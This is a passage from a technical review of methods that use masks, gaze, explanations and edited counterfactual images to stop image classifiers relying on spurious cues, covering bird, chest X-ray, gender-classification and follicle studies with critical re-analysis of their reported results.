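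The method also has limited success with texture. Texture is part of the object, so drawing a box around a region cannot separate it from shape. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with altered textures. On test images where shape and texture suggested different classes, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. When the whole network was trained on the altered photographs, the share was 81.4%.

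### Where marks still have an advantage

Group labels are easy to give, since the annotator only has to choose between land and water. But the developers must already know which cue is misleading, and they need pictures in which it doesn't match the class. If every available picture had the matching background, two of the four groups would be empty and the groups could not be balanced. The skin lesion collection has this problem with its coloured patches.

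Boxes and phrases work without such pictures, but they only partly correct the bias. On Waterbirds-100, both raised worst-group accuracy from 34–40% to about 56%. A network trained on evenly mixed backgrounds reaches 91.9%, so they closed roughly a third of the gap.

A box around the bird should also discourage the classifier from using any other background cue, including ones nobody has noticed, whereas a label for land or water addresses only that distinction. Waterbirds has only one planted cue, so it can't show how much this matters in practice. Group labels can help even when they are imprecise. In a test on celebrity portraits, where hair colour was the label and gender the false cue, Sagawa and colleagues grouped the images by whether the person wore lipstick and by four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used gender and 37.8% with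 ordinary training.

The two kinds of help could also work together. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using masks or explanation maps to select which features the last layer uses, which might remove the need for balanced pictures.

### Swapped backgrounds and newer models

Researchers can also use masks to create pictures missing from the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on photographs whose objects and backgrounds had been randomly recombined. This improved accuracy on new recombined photographs and reduced it only slightly on the originals.

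Two methods from 2026 reduce the work of making such pictures. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) starts from 287 masks that people drew as coarse patches, and trains a detector on them to separate birds from backgrounds in the rest of the training set. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses existing models to find and outline the bird, then uses an image generator to make four copies of each training picture with new backgrounds. These copies are counterexamples, like CAIPI's. Results on Waterbirds may overstate how well this approach works, because the test pictures are also birds pasted onto new backgrounds.

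*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) compares its method directly with GALS and with the boxes of Rao and colleagues on Waterbirds-100. It uses a few image pairs to show the network which differences should not affect its answer, and claims the best result in this setting. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) uses explanations to guide edits to a trained network, and reports a large improvement from only ten cleansed samples. Its experiments use the smaller ResNet-34, so its figures are not comparable with those for ResNet-50.

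Large pretrained models can still have this problem. *SpurLens* (2025) tested whether open-source multimodal language models, which take both pictures and text, could tell if a picture contained a waterbird. None had been trained on Waterbirds specifically for this test, but every model's performance still varied significantly with the false cue. The paper cautions that the pasted pictures look unnatural, which could cause errors even in a model that ignores the background.

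## Chest X-rays: better explanations without better generalisation

In the Waterbirds pictures, the bird and the misleading background occupy different pixels. In medical images, the useful and misleading features are often harder to separate, because a hospital's equipment and routines can affect an entire X-ray, including the part a radiologist examines. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether masks still help in this setting. They came to doubt the common assumption that a classifier whose explanation maps stay on the right anatomy will also do well on images from elsewhere.

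### Three tasks with a reversed cue

In the first task, which was synthetic, a ResNet-18 had to tell images with one cross from images with two. The crosses could appear anywhere, but every training image also contained a small box, in the bottom left corner if there was one cross and in the bottom right if there were two. The corners were swapped in the validation and test images. Without correction, the network's AUC was 0, whereas guessing would give 0.5. The network had followed the box and therefore ranked every one-cross and two-cross pair the wrong way round.

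The second task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the training set, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest, while in the validation and test sets, 90% came from the NIH. Each set had equal numbers of sick and healthy patients and equal numbers of images from each source. The researchers used a circular mask that excluded the edges of the image, because earlier work had found classifiers that used the patient's shoulder.

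The third task was to detect pneumonia. The false cue was the camera view, meaning whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. Again, 90% of the sick patients had one view in training and the other in testing. Here the masks were boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of pneumonia.

A classifier that used only the hospital or only the view would have an AUC of 0.10 on these test sets, because it would rank 1% of sick-healthy pairs correctly and tie on 18%, with each tie counting as half. With the hospital cue, the uncorrected network scored 0.70, compared with 0.93 on a version of the data in which the cue carried no information. With the view cue, it scored 0.20, compared with 0.76. The network's decisions therefore depended partly on the hospital in the first case and mainly on the view in the second.

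### GradMask, ActDiff and scrambled images

Like RRR, GradMask penalises input gradients outside the permitted region, but it differentiates another quantity. For two classes with raw scores $\hat y_0$ and $\hat y_1$, its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\Big\|\frac{\partial\,|\hat y_0-\hat y_1|}{\partial x}\circ(1-M)\Big\|_2$$

where $M$ is 1 inside the permitted region and 0 outside. The difference shows up when the network is unsure. In the earlier example with two inputs, the RRR penalty was $((1-2p)\,w_2)^2$, which vanishes at $p = 0.5$. GradMask's penalty in that example is $|w_2|$ at every level of confidence, so the classifier can't reduce it just by becoming less certain.

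ActDiff (activation difference) works without input gradients. The program makes a second copy of each image in which it randomly shuffles the pixels outside the mask. It passes both copies through the network and penalises the distance between the resulting activations $o$ in a late layer:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\big\|o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x)\big\|_2$$

If a box in the corner affects the activations, shuffling the corner's pixels changes the activations and raises the penalty. RRR and GradMask control only the response to tiny changes in the pixels, whereas shuffling makes large ones. Shuffling also preserves the pixels' overall brightness, so it doesn't add a black border that the network could learn to recognise.

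Two other methods use the same scrambled copies. Masked training trains the classifier only on these copies and tests it on ordinary images. An adversarial method trains a second network to distinguish the classifier's activations for scrambled images from those for intact ones, and trains the classifier to prevent this.

On the crosses, the original assumption mostly held. ActDiff and masked training solved the task, as did the adversarial method, with more difficulty. GradMask and RRR stopped the network from relying on the box, but their training was unstable and they never reached the best scores. Across all runs, AUC tended to be higher when the maps overlapped more with the crosses. Masked training was an exception, because its maps still highlighted the box.

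### Results on the X-rays

For the X-rays, Viviano and colleagues trained ten networks with each method, each with a different random seed. The table gives the average AUC on the test images and the overlap between the maps and the masks. To measure overlap, they kept as many of a map's strongest pixels as the mask contains, then divided the area these pixels share with the mask by the total area the two cover. The maps come from integrated gradients, an explainer that adds up input gradients along a path from a black image to the real one.

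| Training | Hospital cue: AUC | Overlap | No hospital cue: AUC | View cue: AUC | Overlap | No view cue: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
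| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

With the hospital cue, ActDiff and GradMask greatly improved the maps but raised AUC by only 0.03 and 0.04, less than the baseline's standard deviation of 0.05. Masked training had the highest AUC, although its average map highlighted the shoulder even more than the uncorrected network's did.

AUC and overlap disagreed most sharply for the view cue, where ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. If a mask covers a share $q$ of the image, a randomly placed map of the same size has an expected overlap of roughly $q/(2-q)$, which is about 0.05 for a mask covering a tenth of the image. The uncorrected maps may therefore have been little better than random, which makes the fall less dramatic.

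GradMask improved the overlap but reached an AUC of only 0.49. Viviano and colleagues count this as a failure because it is no better than guessing. That seems harsh, because the network would otherwise have scored 0.20. GradMask evidently weakened the influence of the view, but the classifier was still unusable.

The experiments did not test RRR fairly. In both tasks with a cue, the automatic search for settings chose a penalty weight of 0.0001, the lowest value it could try, which almost switched the penalty off. Ross and colleagues had mostly used a weight of 1,000, though on much smaller images. When Viviano and colleagues later set the weight to 1, RRR still did not beat the uncorrected network.

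### Cues without a location

Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one region of the image. For example, one hospital's X-rays might be slightly brighter all over. A network can measure that brightness inside the permitted circle, where RRR and GradMask penalise nothing. ActDiff does not prevent this either, because the brightness inside the circle is the same in both copies. The network could then use the brightness to identify the hospital, even with perfect maps.

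A cue can also have a specific location but lie inside the permitted region. In the view task, Viviano and colleagues averaged the sick and the healthy patients' images separately, and the two averages differed strongly in the lungs as well as in the shoulders and torso. A box around an infected part of the lung therefore still contains information about the view. *Mask of Truth*, a study that hid different parts of medical images from classifiers, describes a similar problem with eye photographs, where a glaucoma classifier could be focusing on the correct region but using the wrong feature in it.

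A model can also have a good AUC but a poor map. If a convolutional network learns a useful pattern detector from the lungs, that detector can respond to similar textures in the shoulder, and the map will highlight the shoulder. This may be why masked training generalised better even though its maps looked worse.

The concept directions that researchers tested on skin lesions are one answer to cues without a location.

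### Tuning on the reversed cue

Viviano and colleagues chose the settings and the training checkpoint to keep for each network by measuring performance on validation images with the same reversed cue as the test images. A developer with data from a single hospital would have no such images. The researchers therefore ran a check with five networks per method, using validation images with the same cue as the training images and fixing the penalty weights at 1.

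The gains with the hospital cue held up in this check. GradMask scored 0.74 and masked training 0.78, against 0.64 without correction. With the view cue, ActDiff scored 0.33, below the uncorrected network's 0.37. Its settings were almost the same as in the main experiment, where its penalty weight was 1.6, so its earlier score of 0.68 was probably largely due to keeping the network that did best on reversed images. The uncorrected network's score also rose from 0.20 to 0.37 between the two experiments, so the comparison is not exact.

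It is also odd that ActDiff scored higher when the view was misleading (0.68) than when it carried no information (0.60). A network that had stopped using the view should score about the same in both cases. Choosing networks by their performance on reversed images may have favoured some that relied on the view in the reversed direction.

Another check casts doubt on whether the ActDiff penalty was responsible. When the researchers let the search try much smaller penalty weights, it settled on less than a trillionth for the view task, and AUC was still 0.71. They suspect that the penalty is powerful even at tiny weights because the boxes are small, but it is hard to see how a term with so little weight could affect training. The improvement may instead have come from the learning rate, which was nearly 600 times lower than for the uncorrected network. It may also have come from passing the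 scrambled images through the network, which can shift the running averages that a ResNet uses to normalise its activations. The researchers did not separate these possible causes. ActDiff's networks still show that better generalisation can come with a worse map, but they are weak evidence that the penalty caused the improvement.

The wider search also reversed ActDiff's worst result, a drop in AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 when there was no hospital cue. The original search had picked too strong a penalty, and with the penalty almost off, AUC returned to 0.93. The standard deviation of 0.20 in the original runs suggests that training had collapsed in only some of them. On the view task without a cue, however, AUC was 0.61 even with a tiny penalty weight, compared with 0.76 for the uncorrected network.

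Viviano and colleagues recommend drawing validation images from a different environment, and note that nobody needs to know exactly how it differs. This is sensible, but a developer who has labelled images from a second hospital could also train on them, for instance by retraining the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with bird images.

The small training sets, of 5,542 and 2,696 images, are another reason for caution. So is the cue's flip from 90% to 10%, which is far more extreme than most differences between hospitals. The circular mask was also crude. It excluded the edges of the image but allowed everything in the middle, so a high overlap with it doesn't show that a network was using the heart.

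### Why removing a false cue can cost accuracy

A correction can lower accuracy even if it removes exactly the right cue and damages nothing else. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this with a small linear model. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be two real signs of a disease with severity $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$. A false cue, $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$, is correlated with these signs. For example, $s$ might be the use of a portable scanner, which doctors choose for patients with certain symptoms.

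The training data consist of one patient, who has the first sign but not the second, so $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = 0$, $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many sets of weights fit this patient perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent does in simple models of this kind.

Without the cue, $z_1$ needs a weight of 2, and $z_2$ gets 0 because nothing in the data involves it. With the cue, the model can split the work and give $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each, which reduces the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Its prediction is then

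$$\hat y = z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

so the cue has given the model an indirect weight of $\alpha$ on the sign it never saw. For a new patient with only the second sign, the true severity is 2. The model without the cue predicts 0, an error of 2, while the model with the cue has an error of $|\alpha - 2|$. If $\alpha$ is 2, the cue makes the prediction exactly right, and removing it can only do harm. If $\alpha$ is −1, the error with the cue is 3, and removing it helps. In general, removal costs accuracy for this patient whenever $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 4.

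With a third sign, removing the cue can affect groups of patients differently. Suppose all three signs have a true weight of 2 and the cue is $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$. As before, training on the same patient gives $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each. Removing $s$ then raises the error from 0 to 2 for patients with only the second sign, but lowers it from 4 to 2 for patients with only the third.

Khani and Liang also prove that removing a cue can increase the error even when the data are balanced so that the cue is statistically independent of the label in both training and testing. This could in principle explain part of ActDiff's drop in performance on the balanced hospital data, although the overly strong penalty is the simpler explanation. Khani and Liang's remedy uses unlabelled data to train a model that ignores the cue but keeps the original model's accuracy. A hospital usually has plenty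 of unlabelled X-rays, so this may be more practical than collecting new labels.

### Maps as a warning sign at a new hospital

Unlike Viviano and colleagues, who built their shifts artificially, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) studied real shifts between hospitals, on a much larger scale, in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays, without using any marks, and tested them on 25,554 images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

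For each map, they divided the share of importance that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. If plausible maps tend to accompany correct decisions, this score should be higher when the network correctly reports a finding than when it raises a false alarm. The table compares how well this score and the convolutional network's own confidence separated correct reports from false alarms. As with AUC, 0.5 is no better than chance.

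| Test images | Map concentrated on the chest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The maps clearly helped to identify the network's errors only in Hanoi, and even there they were less informative than its confidence. Combining the two did not improve error detection. At the NIH, among equally confident decisions, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so an error detector calibrated there learned to treat such maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi the relation was reversed, and adding the map made the detector worse. Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal comes from differences in which diseases the network reported at each hospital.

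They attribute the weak results to the fact that confident false alarms, like real findings, rest on strong evidence located in the chest. But the chest is a large region, so this test doesn't rule out that comparing the evidence with the exact site of disease would be more useful.

### Training on radiologists' marks and gaze

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *On the Interplay of Human-AI Alignment, Fairness, and Performance Trade-offs*. They trained a vision transformer to match its attention to regions that radiologists had marked for nodules, fluid around the lungs and fluid in the lungs. They report that it performed considerably better on all three conditions when tested on X-rays from other hospitals, but they show this only in charts, without giving the numbers. The network's attention still peaked inside the marked region in less than a quarter of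 cases, up from between 3% and 14%.

In a control experiment that supports their claim, Luo and colleagues replaced the radiologists' regions with random ones. Performance got worse, so the benefit did not come merely from adding a second training goal. They also compared the network's performance between men and women and between age groups. They count improvements in 27 of 30 comparisons, but six of the 30 measure the match with the radiologists' marks instead of fairness. Of the 24 gaps between groups that they list, 18 shrank and six grew. The gaps were smaller when up to 75% of the training data had marks, but widened again at 100%.

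Eye tracking can also turn radiologists' gaze into marks on an image. *GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from eight readers who had each examined the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times. The study blacked out whatever a reader had not looked at, trained networks on the masked images, and then retrained the final layers on the intact ones. This is close to masked training, with gaze in place of a drawn mask. The networks were then tested on two outside collections without further training. The table gives AUC in per cent, averaged over seven types of network.

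| Gaze used in training | First outside collection | Second outside collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 67.4 |
| One reader (average) | 68.8 | 66.0 |
| Three residents | 70.7 | 67.0 |
| Five radiologists | 70.8 | 66.5 |
| All eight readers | 73.0 | 68.2 |

Training on pooled gaze helped on the first collection. On the second, no group of readers' gaze gave results significantly different from training without gaze, and training on a single reader's gaze made the networks worse. The reader whose gaze helped most at the home hospital ranked last on both outside collections, so a developer who chose a reader by local accuracy would have picked the worst one for those collections.

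Even the gain on the first collection may not come from gaze. The networks without gaze had only their final layers trained, while all the others had every layer retrained on X-rays first. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of gaze from that of the retraining. The obvious comparison would be to train every layer on the same 80 images without blackouts. The researchers also did not measure whether the networks' maps moved towards where the readers had looked.

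A much larger resource than those eighty images now exists. For *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), 501 radiologists and trainees from 71 countries used a cursor to trace the regions they were examining while explaining their reasoning aloud. The dataset contains 103,592 readings of 50,312 X-rays. At an average of 6.9 minutes per reading, that is roughly 12,000 hours of work, which few hospitals could repeat for a cue in their own data.

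## Gender classification: a 2026 test on photographs of people

Explanation feedback takes much less work when the relevant part of each image is already outlined. COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs, includes outlines of people. A gender classifier trained on such photographs may learn a social bias, such as associating a snowboard with men or a shopping cart with women. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Nathanya Satriani and three colleagues in Austria used COCO's outlines to test whether CAIPI, RRR or a combination of the two would make a classifier rely on the person instead, and whether its errors would then fall more evenly on men and women.

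Satriani selected 1,830 photographs, each showing one person, and labelled half of them male and half female. She left out people whose gender was unclear from the picture. The team acknowledges that two categories oversimplify gender. They trained six networks and used EfficientNet-B0, one of the two most accurate, for 22 correction experiments.

A program took the place of a user and treated everything outside the person's outline as irrelevant, much as the leaf team had treated the agar. It selected five images per round. For CAIPI, it made one, three or five copies of each image, altered the background in each copy, and added the copies to the training set. With five copies per image, each round added 25 images to a training set that began with 1,198. For RRR, it penalised the classifier for relying on the background. The combination of the two methods applied this penalty to CAIPI's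 copies.

The altered backgrounds were weaker counterexamples than they could have been, because the program changed them in ways that preserve shapes, such as inverting colours or reducing the number of shades. A snowboard with inverted colours still looks like a snowboard, and the copy is still labelled "male". Pasting in backgrounds from photographs of the other gender would have broken the link between the snowboard and the label.

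### Bounded Logit Attention

The team drew maps with Grad-CAM and Bounded Logit Attention (BLA), an explainer built into the network. *Bounded logit attention* (Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer, 2021) introduced BLA, and its last two authors also worked on the gender study.

The last convolutional layer describes each cell of a coarse grid, 7 by 7 in their main experiments, with a list of numbers $f_i$. An ordinary network of this kind averages the lists from all the cells and classifies the image from the average. BLA first gives each cell a score $g_i$, caps the score at zero, and uses the result to calculate a weighted average $v$:

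$$\ell_i=\min(g_i,0),\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{\theta \ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta \ell_j}},\qquad v=\sum_i q_i f_i$$

The setting $\theta$ controls how sharply the weights $q_i$ differ. After training, the network keeps only the cells whose capped score is exactly zero and averages them with equal weight. Those cells form the explanation map.

Suppose four cells have scores of 2, 0.5, −1 and −3, and $\theta$ is 1. The capped scores are 0, 0, −1 and −3, which give weights of about 41%, 41%, 15% and 2%. After training, the first two cells get half the weight each and the others get none. The cap lets any number of cells tie for the top score, so the map can cover more cells for a person who fills the frame than for one in the distance.

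Information from a discarded cell can't reach the final classification, so Baumhauer and colleagues describe the maps as faithful by construction. The maps show which cells the classifier used, but not necessarily which pixels, because each cell also responds to its surroundings, as in the leaf network. A cell over a woman's shoulder may carry information about the kitchen behind her.

The module reduced accuracy slightly, from 83.6% to 82.3% on photographs of 120 dog breeds. In a separate study, 62 volunteers judged BLA's map more reasonable than Grad-CAM's 71% of the time and preferred Grad-CAM's 14% of the time. These judgments measure only how sensible a map looks.

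### Better maps, usually at a cost in accuracy

Satriani and colleagues used the Dice score to measure the overlap between the maps and the people, as Hagos and colleagues did for clothing. They also measured the share of each map's total importance that fell on the background. The table shows eight of their 23 results. "Confident" means that the program selected images the network classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. "Uncertain" means that it selected images for which the network was about equally confident in the two classes.

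| Training | Overlap with person | Importance on background | Accuracy (%) | Women's share of errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.316 | 0.74 | 74.58 | 53.8 |
| CAIPI, uncertain, 1 copy | 0.343 | 0.70 | 75.42 | 52.8 |
| CAIPI, uncertain, 5 copies | 0.229 | 0.82 | 71.19 | 48.7 |
| CAIPI, confident, 1 copy | 0.381 | 0.71 | 72.88 | 54.0 |
| CAIPI, confident, 5 copies | 0.502 | 0.58 | 66.10 | 52.0 |
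| RRR, uncertain, Grad-CAM | 0.301 | 0.69 | 68.42 | 54.2 |
| RRR, confident, BLA | 0.356 | 0.64 | 72.35 | 53.0 |
| Combination, confident, BLA, 1 copy | 0.463 | 0.54 | 74.85 | 53.2 |

The uncorrected network's map highlighted 35% of the person and 31% of the background, so it barely favoured the person. CAIPI with confident images and five copies changed these figures to 49% and 18%. CAIPI does not use Grad-CAM in training, so this improvement is better evidence than one in a map that a penalty had directly targeted. More than half of the importance still fell on the background.

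Accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points in that setting. As with the horse photographs, the network may have stopped using a cue that still works on the test images. It may also have overfitted to a few easy images and their oddly coloured copies. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers highlight one CAIPI setting that improved accuracy from 74.58% to 75.42%, a gain of one or two correctly classified photographs. They report 257 test images, but their training, validation and test sets add up to 1,712 images, 118 fewer than the full collection. The accuracies of the uncorrected network and all six CAIPI networks each match a whole number of correct answers out of 118, but none does out of 257. If the test set had 118 images, the number of correct answers rose from 88 to 89.

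The combination with BLA and one copy looks like the best compromise, since it raised the overlap to 0.463 and kept accuracy at 74.85%. But the paper gives only one set of map scores for the uncorrected network, so part of that rise may come from comparing maps drawn by different explainers. RRR alone changed the maps only slightly. The paper doesn't give the weight of RRR's penalty or the variation between training runs for any method.

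### Which images to correct

Active learning usually selects images for feedback that the classifier is uncertain about because, as Teso and Kersting note, it is likely to get them wrong. This makes sense for correcting labels, but it can miss images with a strong false cue, such as the wolves in snow.

The gender study supports choosing images the classifier is confident about, at least for improving the maps. In all 11 pairs of experiments that differed only in how the program chose images, confident predictions gave a higher overlap. They also gave higher accuracy in eight pairs, all except the three that used CAIPI. Satriani and colleagues suggest that reliable predictions are a better basis for feedback. Alternatively, confident predictions may have relied more on the background, so there was more of that reliance for corrections to remove.

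The choice of images also affects the people who give feedback. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) found that annotators had more trouble labelling the uncertain images correctly as the classifier improved. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, warn that the selected cases can give people a false impression of the classifier's quality. A user who saw only confident, correct predictions would probably overestimate it. The paper proposes letting the person choose the images, guided by a summary of the classifier's overall behaviour.

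A person can also pick out bad explanations. *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 5,000 COCO photographs of men and women. An annotator inspected the maps for 750 validation images, judged 232 of them unreasonable and drew masks of the areas the network should use. The researchers then retrained a ResNet-50 with different selections of masks, using a reward method based on Grad-CAM. Overlap here means the shared area divided by the total area.

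| Images with masks | Number of masks | Overlap | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.23 | 82.13 |
| Wrong predictions | 119 | 0.32 | 82.53 |
| Unreasonable maps | 232 | 0.34 | 81.86 |
| Either | 295 | 0.36 | 82.93 |

Selecting by explanation required someone to inspect every map and produced only slightly more overlap than selecting by wrong predictions. The difference was not statistically significant. At best, masks added only six correct answers out of 750. They helped more when training data was very scarce, but the gain fell from 7.7% with one image per class to 1.9% with 50.

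More worryingly, the masks made the remaining errors harder to detect from the maps. Without masks, the network made 134 errors, and human judges found the map unreasonable in 101 of them. With all 295 masks, it made 128 errors, and only 34 had an unreasonable map. Gao and colleagues noticed that some of the corrected maps had become so narrow that they no longer showed anything recognisable.

### Fairer shares, more errors

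Satriani and colleagues base their fairness claim on the share of all errors that involve women. When they used CAIPI with confident images and five copies, this share fell from 53.8% to 52.0%, which they present as a more balanced result.

The total number of errors rose at the same time. If the test set had 257 images, the uncorrected network misclassified about 30 men and 35 women, and the corrected one about 42 men and 45 women. These counts are approximate because the published percentages do not give whole numbers. If the test set had 118 images, the total rose from 30 errors to 40. Either way, the corrected network misclassified more women than before, and the split became more even because errors on men rose slightly more. Random guessing would do even better on this measure, because it would split errors about equally.

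The differences are also too small to interpret. A fair coin tossed 65 times lands heads at least 35 times about 30% of the time, so the uncorrected network's errors are not clear evidence of a bias against women. Women's share of the errors rose in five of the 22 correction experiments.

Networks with better maps also did not split their errors more evenly between women and men. CAIPI with uncertain images and five copies came closest to an equal split, with 48.7% of errors on women, but its maps had the lowest overlap of all the experiments. The three networks with the lowest overlaps were all among the four with the most even splits. If ignoring the background made the classifier fairer, one would expect more even splits from the networks with higher overlap.

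### Clothes count as relevant

The outlines include people's clothes, so the feedback marked a dress or a suit as a legitimate reason for the classification. The RRR penalty does not apply to clothes, and CAIPI leaves them unchanged in every copy. A network that classified people only by whether they wore a skirt could therefore go uncorrected by both methods, with maps that lay entirely on the person.

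The corrections might even strengthen such a stereotype. When the background becomes a less reliable cue, training favours whatever still predicts the label, including clothes and hair. Satriani and colleagues say they expected clothing-based bias and wanted to address it, among other stereotypes, but masks of the whole person can't correct it.

Marking clothes as irrelevant would only partly solve the problem. Someone assigned the labels by judging people's appearance in photographs, probably partly from their clothes and hair. To that extent, clothing is part of what "male" and "female" mean in this dataset. Leaving out people whose gender seemed unclear may also have removed many who do not dress stereotypically, and a test for clothing bias would need those people.

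### What would settle the claim

An earlier experiment came closer to a suitable test by adding a cue to the training images and then reversing its link to gender. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, added a green star to the top left corner of a third of the men's photographs in a training set of 1,000 COCO images. In the validation and test sets, the star appeared on all the women and none of the men. The network's accuracy was 74% on images without stars but 47.6% on the test set.

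Twelve people experienced with image classifiers then marked the parts of the validation images that the network should use. Networks retrained with their masks scored 82.95% on average, against 79.0% for a network retrained without masks. The masks seem to have helped, but most of the recovery did not depend on them. It probably came from the validation images, where stars appeared only on women, as in the test set. Both scores are well above the 74% that the original network reached without stars, so the retrained networks may simply have learned to associate stars with women. Sun and colleagues could have checked this by putting stars on the men in a second test set.

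Satriani and colleagues report no broken-cue test, but they could use the COCO outlines to run one by pasting each person in the test set onto many backgrounds from photographs of men and of women. If the background no longer affected the classifier, its prediction for a given person would stay the same on every background. The backgrounds should differ in colour as well as in the objects they contain, since *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023) found that the average colour of a COCO photograph predicts the gender label better than chance.

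To support a fairness claim, the researchers would also need to report separate error rates for men and women, repeat the training several times and use far more photographs. Distinguishing a 53.8% share of errors from an even split would take roughly 670 errors, or about 2,600 test images at the uncorrected network's accuracy. A second dataset and feedback from real users would show whether the result holds outside this hand-picked collection. Testing for clothing stereotypes would require different edits, which change only the person's clothes.

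## Edited image pairs: feedback on what would change the decision

Masks help little when the false cue is a property of the object itself, such as its size. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in a program that classifies ovarian follicles, the structures that hold egg cells. Toxicologists count follicles in rat tissue to test whether a chemical harms reproduction. A primordial follicle has one ring of granulosa cells around the egg cell, while a growing follicle has more. Growing follicles are usually larger too, but size does not define the class.

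The program scored well on test images, but its LRP maps did not highlight the rings of cells or show what the program used instead. The team then trained a classifier on cut-out follicles and used a generative model, which produces realistic images, to edit each picture until the classifier's answer changed. The generative model changed the answer from primordial to growing by enlarging the follicle without adding any cells, so the classifier was apparently relying on size.

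Researchers call such an edited picture a counterfactual explanation. It shows a change that would have led to a different decision, and a person can then say whether that change should have mattered.

### How a program finds the edit

Let $f(x)$ be positive when the classifier assigns image $x$ to its original class and negative when it chooses the other class. The usual search looks for the closest realistic image on the other side:

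$$\min_{\tilde x}\; d(x,\tilde x)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(\tilde x)<0\ \text{ and }\ \tilde x\in\mathcal M$$

Here $d$ measures how far the edited image $\tilde x$ is from the original, and $\mathcal M$ is the set of images that look like real data. Without the second condition, the search tends to find an adversarial example, in which faint noise flips the decision without showing a person which cues the classifier uses.

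Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that the edited image closest to the original is not always the most useful. For a face on the border between serious and smiling, a clear change to the mouth explains more than a faint change to many unrelated pixels. Their generator, SCE (smooth counterfactual explorer), adds noise to the image and cleans it with a diffusion model, which has learned to turn noisy images into realistic ones. SCE computes the gradient of the classifier's score through the cleaning steps, which filters out many unrealistic changes.

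Even realistic images can exploit small quirks in a classifier, so SCE follows the gradients of a smoother copy trained to imitate the original. It also repeatedly resets parts of the picture to their original pixels so that only a few features change. Once the original classifier's decision flips, SCE can start a second edit that cannot repeat the first. If a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background, and the first edit removes the bow tie, the second has to change the hat or the background.

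### One follicle through the cycle

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses these edits to correct a classifier in rounds. In one example, the classifier correctly labels a small primordial follicle with one ring of cells.

1. Edit. The generator changes the picture until the classifier answers "growing". The follicle is now larger but still has one ring.
2. Judge. A teacher, who may be a person or a program, compares the two pictures and decides whether the follicle's true class has changed. It has not, so this is a false counterfactual.
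3. Add. The enlarged follicle joins the training set with the label "primordial".
4. Retrain. The developers train the classifier on the larger set, and the generator makes new edits for the next round.

If the edit had added a second ring of cells, the teacher would have accepted it as a true counterfactual. The 2023 version of CFKD also added true counterfactuals, with their new label, but later versions discard them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that true counterfactuals mostly resemble images that are already common, so adding them would increase the imbalance. False counterfactuals fill the rare groups; for example, the follicle collection has 776 small primordial follicles but only 155 large ones, and the enlarged follicle adds another large one.

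These images are counterexamples like CAIPI's, but the generator targets whatever the classifier responds to, which can weaken a cue faster than random changes do. In the earlier agar example, after adding one randomly recoloured copy of each image, the agar rule was still right 75% of the time. If the added copy always had its agar switched, the rule would be right only 50% of the time.

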